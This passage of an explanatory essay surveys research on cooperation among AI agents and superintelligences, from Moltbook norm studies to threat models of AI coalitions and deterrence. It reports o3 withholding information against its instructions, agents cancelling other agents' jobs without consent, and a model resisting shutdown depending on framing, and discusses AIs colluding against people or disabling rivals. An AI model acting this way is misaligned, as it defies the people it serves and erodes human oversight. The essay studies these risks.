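| Feng and colleagues | Whether posts in a community resemble one another, and whether agents object to intrusions | 130 of 189 communities had a recognisable pattern |
| Li and colleagues | Whether an agent's posts change after votes or contact with others | No more change than chance would produce |
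| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Whether replies and votes do what they do on human sites | 3.3% of interactions were mutual, against 22–60% on human sites |

Feng and colleagues grouped similar posts within each community and had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group showed a clear norm. But posts can be alike for reasons other than a norm. For example, agents that run the same script will produce the same posts even if they never read each other's. Some of the groups consisted of near-identical commands for trading a digital token, and these commands made up 57% of all posts in the first month.

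The evidence of enforcement comes from agents that objected to the token posts. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing the scheme in communities devoted to other subjects, and 305 of these were complaints about it. The complaints show disapproval, but the study did not test whether they had any effect on the agents responsible. They would be a weak sanction if they changed nothing and did those agents no harm.

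Li and colleagues tested whether votes changed what agents posted, though they did not test the effect of these complaints. They divided each agent's posts into batches of ten and checked whether the next batch moved towards the posts that had received the best votes and away from those with the worst. It did so no more than when they shuffled the votes at random. Agents' posts also did not become more like the ones they had commented on.

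Feng and colleagues do report that agents responded to votes. After their most popular post, 71% of agents wrote posts that were less like their self-descriptions. This is compatible with the other result, because an agent can drift away from its description without drifting towards what others liked. Agents' output also became less like their descriptions over their first week, so some of the change may be unrelated to popularity.

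Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents rarely interacted in ways that could support a norm. The author never returned to the discussion on 91% of posts with comments, and 97% of comments received no upvotes. On posts, downvotes, the easiest sanction available, were less than 1% as common as upvotes. The researchers also used archived copies of the site's instructions to trace how agents responded when the rules changed. Limits on how often an agent could post had an immediate effect, but agents ignored advice to upvote good posts or stay on topic until it became an explicit step in their instructions.

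The rules that clearly held on Moltbook were therefore the ones its operators imposed, which is closer to domination than to a norm. The agents also had little to lose, because they didn't depend on one another. A superintelligence that needed its neighbours' computing power would have more reason to care what they thought.

### What would count as a norm of their own?

Anagnou and Salge criticise most of the experiments above for specifying what the agents should care about. The agents in the donor game had instructions to maximise their resources, and those in the naming game to maximise their points. Once an experimenter has set such goals, the results follow largely from the payoffs, as older mathematical models predict. Laboratory experiments on people also set goals, but researchers already know a lot about what people care about outside the laboratory.

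The second part of the charge is that language models learn from human writing, which is full of people conforming, punishing cheats and worrying about their reputations, so it would be no surprise if models did likewise. In one study that Anagnou and Salge discuss, models were shown several simulated participants giving the same wrong answer to a question, and often abandoned their own earlier correct answer. The participants were only text and couldn't approve or disapprove of anything. Anagnou and Salge call this an emulated stake, meaning that the model acts as if agreement mattered, because it mattered to the people whose writing the model learned from.

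They propose three tests for a norm, which don't depend on what happens inside the agents:

1. The agents' behaviour becomes more alike.
2. The regularity disappears when the agents can no longer reward or punish one another. (It also counts if they once upheld it this way and have since made it a habit.)
3. Similar populations can settle on different rules.

The second test excludes animals that all drink at the only water hole. The third excludes a race between trading firms to have the fastest connection, which always ends at the limit of current technology. The naming game passes all three tests, though it passes the third only weakly because of the models' biases. Anagnou and Salge therefore count its result as a norm, since an agent loses points when its partner fails to match. Under the definitions used here, it is a convention, because no agent could gain by breaking it.

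Pricing algorithms are a cleaner example. In a 2020 study that Anagnou and Salge describe, algorithms that learned by trial and error set prices in a simulated market. They came to keep prices above the competitive level and used temporary price wars to punish any that undercut them. Across 1,000 identical runs, they settled on different prices. The algorithms hadn't read about human cartels, so they weren't echoing human text, although the experimenters had given them profit as a goal. A norm can also serve the agents that uphold it at the expense of everyone else, as this one did at the expense of customers.

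To find norms that depend on neither source, Anagnou and Salge suggest giving agents realistic tasks with no score attached. For example, a purchasing agent told to get a good deal would have to decide how much the other side's interests mattered. Researchers could then let many such agents interact, and compare models before and after the training that makes them helpful, to see where any concern for others came from. They would need to judge the agents by their actions, since an agent may apologise for breaking a rule and then break it again.

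Such a norm would still be rooted in training, just as human norms are rooted in evolution and upbringing, but it would belong to the agents in the sense that they, not the experimenters, had made it a rule and kept it in force. A superintelligence might recognise an experiment and follow whatever rule it thought the researchers wanted to see. It might find it harder to anticipate the test Anagnou and Salge suggest, which is to replay the records of working systems with the agents' means of rewarding and punishing one another removed.

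## Does greater intelligence bring greater cohesion?

Bargaining, predicting others and upholding norms all take skill, so superintelligences might be better at them than people or present-day AIs. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, debated online whether people could count on superintelligent systems not to join forces against them.

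### Twenty minds or many tools?

Yudkowsky imagines twenty entities much smarter than people, all of which would do better by cooperating than by defecting against one another. He thinks it would be hubris to expect people to make them defect, because the AIs would not want to produce the outcome people had planned and might find a strategy nobody had thought of. In one simple strategy he suggests, each AI simulates a range of minds that the others might have, and cooperates if it expects enough cooperation in return.

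This requires only that the AIs have something to gain from working together, even if their goals differ. Yudkowsky thinks they would, unless their goals were exact opposites or something equally unusual. Suppose a joint project succeeds if at least 15 of the 20 AIs take part. Each participant gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 4 if it fails, while an AI that stays out gets nothing. An AI should take part if it puts the chance of success above 4/14, or about 29%, so the AIs could be quite unsure of one another and still cooperate.

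However, if every AI expected the rest to stay out, all would stay out. The project is a kind of stag hunt, in which accurate prediction helps because no AI gains by abandoning a project that will succeed. If AIs that stayed out shared in the gains, each would prefer to leave the work to others, and prediction might not be enough to make them cooperate.

Yudkowsky believes that people couldn't join such a coalition, because they couldn't model the AIs well enough to know when to trust them. Anyone who understood AIs that well wouldn't need twenty of them, because they could bargain with one, or build one that they knew would cooperate. He doesn't claim to have a proof. He accepts that some possible set of twenty superintelligences would include a defector, and that weaker AIs might fail to cooperate. But he doubts that people could achieve enough with weaker AIs before stronger ones arrived.

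Drexler replies that general remarks about smart entities can't rule out promising approaches to safety, which would take something like a theorem. He also rejects the picture of twenty minds. He treats intelligence as a property, such as skill at prediction or problem-solving, that a system can have without being an agent with lasting goals, so he writes about systems that perform tasks "at a superintelligent level". Such a system might design a better turbine than any engineer could and then stop, with no further plans that an alliance could advance. He thinks language models already fit badly into a theory built around agents, since they learn to predict text and can simulate many agents without obviously being one.

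Drexler also argues that joint action becomes hard when systems are many and diverse and have no shared history. Suppose a plan needs every system's cooperation, and each cooperates independently with probability 95%. Two systems would both cooperate about 90% of the time, but twenty would all cooperate only about 36% of the time. The AIs Yudkowsky describes, however, would each choose based on what they expected the others to do, so their decisions would not be independent.

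Much of this disagreement is about what people will build. If superintelligences have goals that outlast their current tasks and would all gain from cooperating, Yudkowsky's argument is hard to dismiss. If most of them are more like the turbine designer, they may have no reason to fight or conspire, although their owners could still use them against one another. Nobody can observe either kind of population yet, but researchers can check whether more capable models cooperate more.

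### Unwilling or unable?

To cooperate, an agent has to see what would help the group and then do it. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) separate these two steps in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. In their experiment, ten copies of a model worked on tasks that each required four pieces of information, many of which other agents held. Agents could request and send pieces without penalty, and a sender kept its own copy. The instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue. A simple program that always requested pieces, sent them and submitted tasks immediately completed about 204 tasks in 20 rounds.

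OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of that total, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. To find out why, the researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one version, software requested every missing piece, so a shortfall would come mainly from agents failing to send what others needed. In another, software answered every request truthfully, so a shortfall would come from agents failing to ask for the right pieces or to submit finished tasks.

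| Tasks completed (% of the program's total) | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

When replies were automated, o3 did almost as well as the program, so it could do the work. It did badly when its only real job was to help others. Its written reasoning also suggests this, since 39% of its recorded thoughts involved withholding information or using it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. In one, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although it had nothing to gain by bargaining. When the researchers paid agents a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece they sent, o3's output almost tripled.

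The contrast with o3-mini is less clear than it looks from the headline figures. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered 95% of requests, but when software made the requests, its score fell to about the same level as o3's. Yadav and colleagues interpret this as unwillingness, but it could also mean that o3-mini coped badly with a large number of requests.

Across the experiment's eight models, general ability had a correlation of only 0.16 with group performance. But with only eight models, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could have missed a fairly strong link. It does show that a model can withhold help toward a common goal even when it is able to help, has been instructed to, and would lose nothing by doing so.

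### The trouble with long memories

More capable agents can often take more of the past into account, which should make it easier to reward cooperation and punish defection. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested this with seven openly available models. Copies of each model played four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, for up to 500 rounds. The agents could see between 0 and 80 past rounds, and they knew the game had a 99% chance of continuing after each round.

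In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, agents cooperated less when they could see more past rounds. In the other ten, they cooperated at least 95% of the time regardless of how many rounds they could see. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two rounds, but only 21% of the time when it could see 80. GPT-OSS-120B, a larger version of the same model, cooperated consistently in that game, so seeing more rounds reduced cooperation more in the weaker model.

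A longer record is more likely to contain a defection. Suppose two agents each defect by accident in 1% of rounds. A record of two rounds will include a defection about 4% of the time, and a record of 80 rounds about 80% of the time. If agents retaliate whenever they see a defection, their retaliation also goes into the record and provokes more. Liu and colleagues found that cooperation largely recovered when they replaced the real record with an equally long one of invented cooperation, so length was not the main problem.

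They also trained one model, Mistral-7B, on examples from just one of the games, in which the reasoning looked ahead to future rounds. With an 80-round record, the model's cooperation rate then rose by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games. Since 98% of the examples ended in cooperation, the model may have learned simply to cooperate as well as to look ahead. The models in this study were much weaker than today's best, but a superintelligence could keep a complete record of its neighbours' behaviour, so its attitude to old offences would matter a great deal.

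### Rules that make cooperation pay

The models tested by Tewolde and colleagues defected in single rounds because defection paid. The researchers then changed the rules in several ways so that selfish players could gain by cooperating:

- **Repetition:** players keep the same partner and will probably meet it again.
- **Reputation:** partners change, but players can see what a new partner did before. In a fuller version, they can also see how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
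- **Mediation:** players can hand their decision to a mediator whose rules everyone knows.
- **Contracts:** players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

The models themselves wrote the proposals for mediation and contracts and voted on them. The table shows average payoffs across four games, scaled so that 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection, in which models that scored well became more common.

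| Rules | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | – |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection for high scores removed the little cooperation seen under the original rules but produced almost full cooperation under the last three. GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, cooperated about half the time in three of the four original games, far more often than the newer models. Yet under mediation it scored only 24% on the scale, compared with 87% for Gemini 3 Flash, partly because it sometimes randomised its moves to stay unpredictable. Among these models, greater skill seems to have made agents better at using arrangements that rewarded cooperation, without making them more generous when no such arrangement existed.

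The best arrangements depended on software that carried out the contracts and the mediator's decisions. Reputation needs less infrastructure, but it worked worst, and slightly worse still when agents had more information about the past.

### Capable agents in weak teams

In larger tasks, agents must also decide who will do what. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running the same Claude model. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping average costs below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

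Teams made less safe choices than single agents, but the size of the gap had no consistent relationship with capability. In one task, the gap was widest for the most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by its teams than for programs written by a single copy. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and no more than 5 points for the two weakest models. In a second task, recommending popular news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points.

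The teams had no conflicting goals and no rivals. Their members mostly kept to their own parts of the program, tested the whole less often, and were less likely to fix a harmful result when they found one. Social scientists call this diffusion of responsibility. On the sepsis task, the average gap across the models was 24 points, but it shrank to 4 in an analysis that accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write a shared safety document.

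A safer program usually cost more, so the teams' choices were not simply wasteful. A population could cooperate smoothly and still neglect something each member would have attended to if working alone.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams of agents, each serving a different user, with a single coordinator that serves everyone. In one setting, teams of 4 to 16 agents shared a computing budget too small for all their users' jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 completed 30% of the possible value, and the coordinator completed 64%. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. Whether the stronger model was worse at teamwork depends on the measure. Opus 5 lost 34 percentage points by working as a team, compared with 20 for Sonnet 5, but its teams kept 47% of the value its coordinator achieved, compared with 38% for Sonnet 5.

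Many agents did nothing, especially in big teams. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of 4 to 10% in teams of 16. Others were too forceful. GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other agents' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually had better group results than other runs of the same scenario, so a group with a higher total could also be more coercive.

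Simple remedies worked well in this study too. Teams of 4 and 8 outperformed the coordinator when they were given a leader told to put the most valuable jobs first. In another setting, agents tried to fit urgent patients into a clinic's full calendar. Opus 5 teams succeeded in 71% of cases, and in 95% when they had clearer instructions about booking. The coordinator succeeded in 84%. The agents evidently had the necessary skills but didn't work out for themselves which procedure to follow.

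### What the newest models do unasked

Agents that are good enough at their work may start to organise themselves. *Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) tested five copies of a model on the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy could test only a few inputs per function before predicting the remaining outputs. The agents knew a message board was available, but their instructions didn't mention other agents or ask them to cooperate, and each was scored only on its own predictions.

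Among the 13 models, those that did better alone tended to post more. GPT-6 Luna posted nothing, while GPT-6 Astra posted about 35 messages per run. But only three models gained much from the board. Google's Argon 4 gained the most, though it posted fewer messages than Astra. Its score rose from 0.63 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is what an agent would get by always answering zero. In one run, an Argon agent asked the others to save their tests until they had a plan, and the group then divided up the inputs. Claude Fable 5.1 did almost as well as Argon when working alone, but its agents mostly posted results after they had finished, when the results were of little use.

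AI agents taking a timed test have traded answers with one another, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). This is some of the best evidence that capable agents can coordinate without instructions. But the agents had no reason to refuse, since posting answers had no downside and no agent lost out when another did well.

Coordination is harder when agents depend on each other's work, as Anthropic found when it switched agents from searching separately for software bugs to building a program together. Similar agents can also hinder each other. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents all responded to a shared warning by avoiding the emptier road, which made their journeys slow. More than half of the 240 human participants averaged less than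 an hour per journey, but none of the agents did. Without the warning, a population of identical agents could stay close to an even split between the roads, so similarity alone did not cause the problem.

Even among recent models, similar acts of cooperation can have different causes. In Perrault and Wilder (2026), *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, models earned credits to pay for their upkeep in a fictional world and could give up some to benefit another model. GPT-5.6 Sol valued the other model's credits as much as its own if the other was a copy or had similar goals, and less otherwise. It became more generous when future partners would see its choices. Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost every partner, whether or not anyone would find out. Cooperation might therefore depend more on reputation in a population of Sol agents than in a population of Fable agents.

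Like Affonso's experiments, *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that models differ in how they play the end of repeated games. GPT-5.2 reliably defected. An opponent that knew which model it faced could time its own defection accordingly.

### How far do these results carry over?

These experiments refute the claim that any increase in capability brings more cooperation, but not Yudkowsky's argument, which concerns entities far more capable than people. Many of the failures disappeared after the researchers added a small bonus, a leader or a clearer procedure. A superintelligence might notice the same problem and propose the same remedy, so these failures are weak evidence that superintelligences would fail in the same way.

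Superintelligences might find it harder to get a remedy adopted. In the experiments, the researchers chose the leader, and the other agents accepted it because they were instructed to. Twenty superintelligences with different goals might agree that they needed a leader but disagree about which of them it should be. Intelligence would help them understand the dispute, but each could also use its intelligence to press its own claim.

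The results also provide little evidence about Drexler's point that diverse systems would find it hard to act together, because most of the groups consisted of copies of one model. Eichhorn and colleagues note that copies may find it easier to agree on a format and work together. They also say they don't know whether a model that ignored its copies would reply to a different model.

Perrault and Wilder's work bears more directly on Drexler's doubt about lasting goals. They described the same copy to GPT-5.6 Sol as either its "continuation" or a "fork". Sol was usually willing to be shut down for the benefit of a continuation, but almost never for a fork. A difference of one word should not matter so much to an agent with settled goals. However, Perrault and Wilder expect developers to give future agents more stable dispositions, because unpredictable agents would be less useful for long,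 independent work. If they are right, the systems would become more like Yudkowsky's agents for commercial reasons.

There is better evidence that capability makes agents more able to cooperate than that it makes them want to. Superintelligences would probably be very good at finding deals, predicting partners and running institutions. They would use those skills to cooperate where it served their goals, but could also use them to exploit a partner where that served their goals better.

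### Are many AIs safer than one?

People might want superintelligences to be cohesive, since a war between them would put humans in danger, but they would also have reason to worry about AIs that worked together too well. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein have worked on the related "polarity problem", the question of whether one superintelligence or several will shape the future. They tentatively conclude that several would be safer.

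One argument starts from the assumption that each new AI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that it shares those values. If a large population survives, about 10% of its members will share them and could speak for human interests. People might also gain influence by joining alliances, as small countries do.

The benefit of having many AIs depends on how many of them must be friendly to keep people safe. If each of twenty AIs has an independent 10% chance of being friendly, the probability that at least one is friendly is 88%. But if people were safe only when at least a quarter of the AIs were friendly, the probability of safety would be about 4%, lower than the 10% chance with one AI. The chances also might not be independent. If all the AIs came from similar training, they might all be friendly or all be unfriendly,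 and twenty would then be little better than one.

Cohesion can make a friendly minority more valuable to people. Suppose a tenth of the AIs are friendly and use their resources for people's benefit. Dividing all resources peacefully and equally among the AIs would then give people a guaranteed 10% of everything instead of a 10% chance of everything. If the value of resources to people rises with the square root of the amount, as in an earlier example, the guaranteed share is worth about 32% as much as having everything, while the 10% chance is worth 10% as much. This assumes that the other AIs respect the friendly minority's share, although they outnumber it nine to one.

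If the AIs were not cohesive, people could become "civilian casualties" of a long war between them. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein consider this the main danger of having many AIs, and they acknowledge that a single AI could be the better bet if the risk of lasting conflict were high enough.

They also doubt that people can count on having several superintelligences to begin with. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI prepares to disable all potential rivals as soon as it can, and the second tries to defend itself in time. The first succeeds if

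time to prepare an attack < second AI's delay + time to prepare a defence.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 3. If the second AI is 15 days behind the first, its defences are ready on day 18 and both survive. If it is 60 days behind, the attack comes before its defences are ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein provisionally think attacks may well be quicker to prepare than defences, which would favour a single winner. The model omits the possibility that the first AI would prefer a bargain to an attack, although the other superintelligences would be potential partners as well as threats.

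### A peace that leaves people out

Even if several superintelligences survived and kept the peace, people could lose their bargaining power. Suppose people run power plants whose output is worth 10 to each of two rival AIs, but only one AI can have it. The AIs would bid against each other, and people could charge close to 10. If the AIs agreed not to compete, or merged, people would face one buyer and might have to accept 1. The AIs would be more cohesive and waste less, but people would be poorer.

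Things would be worse if the AIs no longer needed people at all. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that a bargain only has to leave each side better off than if the talks failed, and that can still leave it much worse off than before the other side existed. If people had 60 before advanced AI and would have 20 after a failed negotiation, they would accept 30. The deal would be peaceful and better for both sides than conflict, but people would have half of what they had before.

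In Mohseni's model, people and an AI population divide a fixed amount of resources, and AI makes the resources people use more productive. If it makes them five times as productive, people need 20% of the total to be as well off as before. An AI that cares only about its own goals can gain from giving them that much only if it would produce less than 80% as much from the same resources without people's labour and institutions. Once it could produce more than that alone, no deal would leave both sides better off than without each other.

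People could still hold out for 20% if they could impose large enough losses on the AI. If the AI is fully independent, they would need to be able to destroy more than 20% of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes that this becomes harder as AIs grow more capable, because the damage people can do becomes small compared with the AIs' output. Cohesion could make it harder still, since AIs that protected one another would be harder to play off against each other.

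After that, how people fare depends on how much the AIs care about them. If the AIs want resources without limit, Mohseni finds that the alignment people need approaches perfect as the AIs become more capable. An AI that cared about people a little might still leave them with less than they had before, because by its own standards it would lose so much with every unit of resources it gave up.

Well-aligned AIs might not stay in the majority. Mohseni's model predicts that if AIs that keep more resources for themselves spread faster, alignment will last only as long as something reliably penalises the misaligned ones. Today, a developer could do this by retiring a model, or customers could by abandoning it. But a misaligned superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone except other superintelligences to penalise, and they would have little reason to intervene if their agreements protected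 only one another.

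## Can peace hold among superintelligences that agree on little else?

Superintelligences could agree to protect one another without sharing any goals. One that wants to prove theorems and one that wants to grow orchids might dispute every galaxy within reach and still both want a rule against blowing up stars. They would then be partially coherent, meaning that they conflict on some matters but support some of the same rules. Bostrom argues that even a divided cosmic host could be partially coherent. If two countries at war each wished for an arbitrator strong enough to end the fighting, both could support a norm of peace. With enough power behind it, that norm would stop the war even though neither side had given up its claims.

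### An arbiter that both sides want

Each side might want an arbiter because it fears that the other would exploit a ceasefire. An arbiter able to punish either side would remove that fear, but the two could still disagree about the terms of peace. In the dispute over the solar array, A would win a war with probability 0.6 and war would cause each side a loss of 10, so the expected value of war is 50 for A and 30 for B. If A holds 40% of the array and the arbiter freezes the front line, A gets only 40 and would rather fight on. Both sides would welcome the arbiter only if they expected it to give A between 50 and 70.

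A side that is almost sure to win will therefore accept only terms that reflect its strength. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, a war would be worth 80 to A and nothing to B. A would reject an arbiter that split the array equally, but both sides would do better than war under an arbiter that gave A 85.

Consent is easier to get before anyone knows who will be stronger. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of becoming the side that would win a war with probability 0.9. War is then worth 40 to each on average, and an equal split is worth 50, so both should agree to an arbiter that will divide the array equally. If A then learns that it is the stronger side, it would gain 30 by escaping the agreement, so the arbiter has to be in place by then and strong enough to enforce the split.

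Bostrom leaves open who would build the arbiter. The rivals could build one together, but each would have to check that the other hadn't corrupted it, as with a joint successor. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes a version that needs no separate arbiter. Two countries write a treaty and verify that every military and law-enforcement AI on both sides has the treaty as part of its goals. If either government then ordered an attack, its own forces would refuse. To guard against gradual changes in the enforcers, the countries store copies of the original AI in several places and periodically reload it to check its successors. All this depends on being able to read an AI's goals from its network, which nobody can yet do reliably, and on finding every hidden robot factory.

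### What would stop the arbiter from ruling?

An arbiter that could defeat everyone else combined could also take everything for itself. The population would then live under domination, and its peace would last only as long as the arbiter wanted it to.

The arbiter could promise restraint, but Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain why such promises are hard to believe. They consider how the United States might reassure its rivals if powerful AI gave it overwhelming superiority. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that later dominates the world, and a country's intentions may change as domination comes within reach. Patell and Guest conclude that a promise of restraint is hard to make credible if rivals are certain that the United States alone will gain the new capabilities, and easier if they have doubts. Rivals would have little doubt about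 an arbiter designed to be overwhelmingly strong, so its promises would be hard to make credible. But if the arbiter is software, others may be able to inspect its intentions and stop it from changing them, which is an advantage over a government.

Patell and Guest's alternative to promises is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes abusing a position of power difficult or impossible. For an arbiter, this could mean making it strong enough to end most wars but too weak to rule. Suppose ten powers each have a strength of 10 and give an arbiter a strength of 15. If one power attacks another, the arbiter and the victim have a combined strength of 25 against the attacker's 10. If the arbiter tries to seize control, it has 15 against the powers' combined 100. The arrangement could still fail if the arbiter won the support of five powers, which would give it 65 against 50.

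A third party can also help warring sides without the power to compel them. Bostrom notes that outsiders sometimes benefit both sides in human wars by delivering aid, promoting the laws of armed conflict, or proposing settlements and rewarding the parties for accepting them. He adds that clumsy meddling can do harm or draw the outsider into the war. A superintelligent mediator might be less clumsy, but the two sides would still need a reason to keep the settlement after the mediator left.

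### When peace enforces itself

The prospect of retaliation is sometimes enough to keep the peace. Suppose two superintelligences play the standard prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. An agent that keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round. If it defects, it gets 5 once and then 1 in every later round, so it gains 2 now and loses 2 in each round that follows.

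Let d be how much the next round counts compared with this one. It is below 1 if the agent is impatient or if there may not be a next round. The round after that counts d², and so on, so the future losses are worth

2(d + d² + d³ + …) = 2d / (1 − d).

This is at least 2, the gain from defecting, when d is at least a half. Each agent only has to care enough about the future, and doesn't have to like the other or share any of its goals.

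Permanent retaliation works badly for agents that make mistakes. If each agent defects by accident in 1% of rounds, peace will last about 50 rounds on average and then end for good. If agents instead retaliate for three rounds and then resume cooperating, they will lose only about 6% of their peaceful rounds to accidents. But a shorter punishment deters less. Three rounds of retaliation are enough if d is at least 0.54, two rounds are enough if d is at least 0.62, and one round is enough only if the agent values the next round as much as this one.

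The victim of a successful attack may be unable to retaliate, so peace may depend on whether bystanders do. Suppose there are ten powers, and one of them can gain 30 by attacking another but loses 5 for each of the other nine that retaliates. If seven retaliate, the attacker loses 35, which is more than it gained. If six retaliate, it breaks even, so they don't deter it. If the attack destroys the victim, seven of the eight bystanders must retaliate to make the attack a net loss.

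The attacker has to guess how many will respond. If it thinks each of the nine will retaliate with probability p, it expects to lose 45p, so an attack is worthwhile on average if p is below two thirds. Retaliating also uses up resources, so each bystander would rather leave it to the others. Metanorms address this problem.

A better weapon or a richer target can make this peace collapse. If the gain from attacking grows to 60, even nine retaliators cannot deter it, because together they inflict only 45. To deter it, each would have to inflict almost 7 instead of 5. Alternatively, the powers could make attacks less rewarding, for example by building data centres that destroy their own chips if captured.

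Alliances are dangerous for the same reason. If four of the ten powers attack together for a joint gain of 30, at most six are left to retaliate. If each can still inflict only 5 on the alliance, the total damage is at most 30, which isn't enough to deter the attack. Closer cooperation among some members can therefore make the whole population less peaceful.

The powers do have to agree on what counts as an attack. If four of the nine think the victim provoked the attack, only five will retaliate. *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, a forum post about dangers to a civilisation spread across the galaxy, suggests limiting how many resources any one power may own, which would be simpler to monitor. A single strong enforcer could uphold the limit, but it might become corrupt or change its values. The powers could instead combine against whoever exceeds the limit. This avoids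 giving anyone so much control, but a few powers that thought the limit was foolish could pool their resources and escape it. According to the post, this is likely to happen often if there are billions of civilisations with diverse goals.

### Making failed bargains less destructive

Rivals that can't agree on a division, an arbiter or a limit may still agree that it is pointless to destroy what they are fighting over. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) study players who each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. The players may be able to do better by jointly changing these instructions so that the representatives consider fewer strategies and value the outcomes differently. A change is a safe Pareto improvement if it leaves no player worse off, however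 the representatives would have played.

In the commitment race described earlier, A and B go to war if A commits to demanding 69 and B commits to demanding 49. Suppose they agree beforehand to replace this war with a lottery that gives A the whole array with probability 0.6. The table lists A's average payoff first.

| How the bargaining goes | With war | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Neither commits | 60, 40 | 60, 40 |
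| Only A commits | 69, 31 | 69, 31 |
| Only B commits | 51, 49 | 51, 49 |
| Both commit | 50, 30 | 60, 40 |

The lottery improves the last row by 10 for each side and leaves the other rows unchanged. In the equilibrium where each side commits 90% of the time, A's average rises from 51.9 to 60 and B's from 31.9 to 40. But A and B can see that they should accept the change without knowing how likely each row is.

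This works only if the representatives bargain as though they still faced a war. Suppose A would have committed and B would have given way, giving A 69. If B's representative now treated a clash as a harmless lottery, it would commit too, and A would average only 60. A would have good reason to reject the change. The representatives must therefore keep treating a clash as worth 50 to A and 30 to B, though it is really worth 60 and 40. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes this as the rough idea behind safe Pareto improvements in general. The agents reduce the damage from conflict but commit to bargaining as if the damage were unchanged.

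If A and B disagree about the odds, they won't agree on the lottery. They could still agree to limit the fighting to a few expendable machines. If this reduced each side's losses from 10 to 2 without affecting the odds, both would be better off after a failed negotiation, whoever was right about their chances. But as with the lottery, they would have to keep bargaining as if the losses were still 10. With losses of 10, both sides prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. With losses of 2, that range shrinks to between 58 and 62, so agents that responded to the lower losses would fight more often.

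### Goals that exist to be threatened

An agent can use a surrogate goal to protect what it values from threats. Suppose the theorem-prover threatens to burn a greenhouse that the orchid-grower values unless it receives some electricity. Anticipating such threats, the grower could have handed its negotiations to a successor with one extra dislike, such as a certain simulation of clouds, which is Clifton's example. If the successor minds the simulation slightly more than the loss of the greenhouse, threatening to run it gives the prover at least as much leverage as threatening the greenhouse. If the successor gives in, the prover still gets its electricity. If the successor refuses and the prover carries out its threat, the prover wastes some computing power and the greenhouse survives.

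The extra dislike has to be slight, because a successor that minded the clouds twice as much as the burning of the greenhouse might give up far more electricity to prevent something harmless. Simulating clouds must also be about as difficult as burning the greenhouse. If it took more resources, the prover might go back to threatening the greenhouse, and if it took far fewer, the prover might make more threats. A spiteful prover wouldn't switch to threatening clouds, because it wants the orchids to burn.

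The prover must also believe that the successor really cares about the clouds. If it suspects that the grower will ignore them and refuse to give in, it will threaten the greenhouse instead. According to Clifton, the version of safe Pareto improvements that Oesterheld and Conitzer propose relies on agents being very good at making commitments and disclosing information. That makes it less useful to early superintelligences that can't read each other's code.

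According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld came up with surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the next year, and Yudkowsky had a similar idea independently. Later work has tried to relax the requirements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) studies commitments that others can verify after the game, and a setting in which players can credibly reveal how they would have played by default. In some cases, an efficient method can determine whether a safe improvement exists, but in others the problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Superintelligences could still find improvements in particular disputes, just as delivery companies find good routes without solving the general routing problem.

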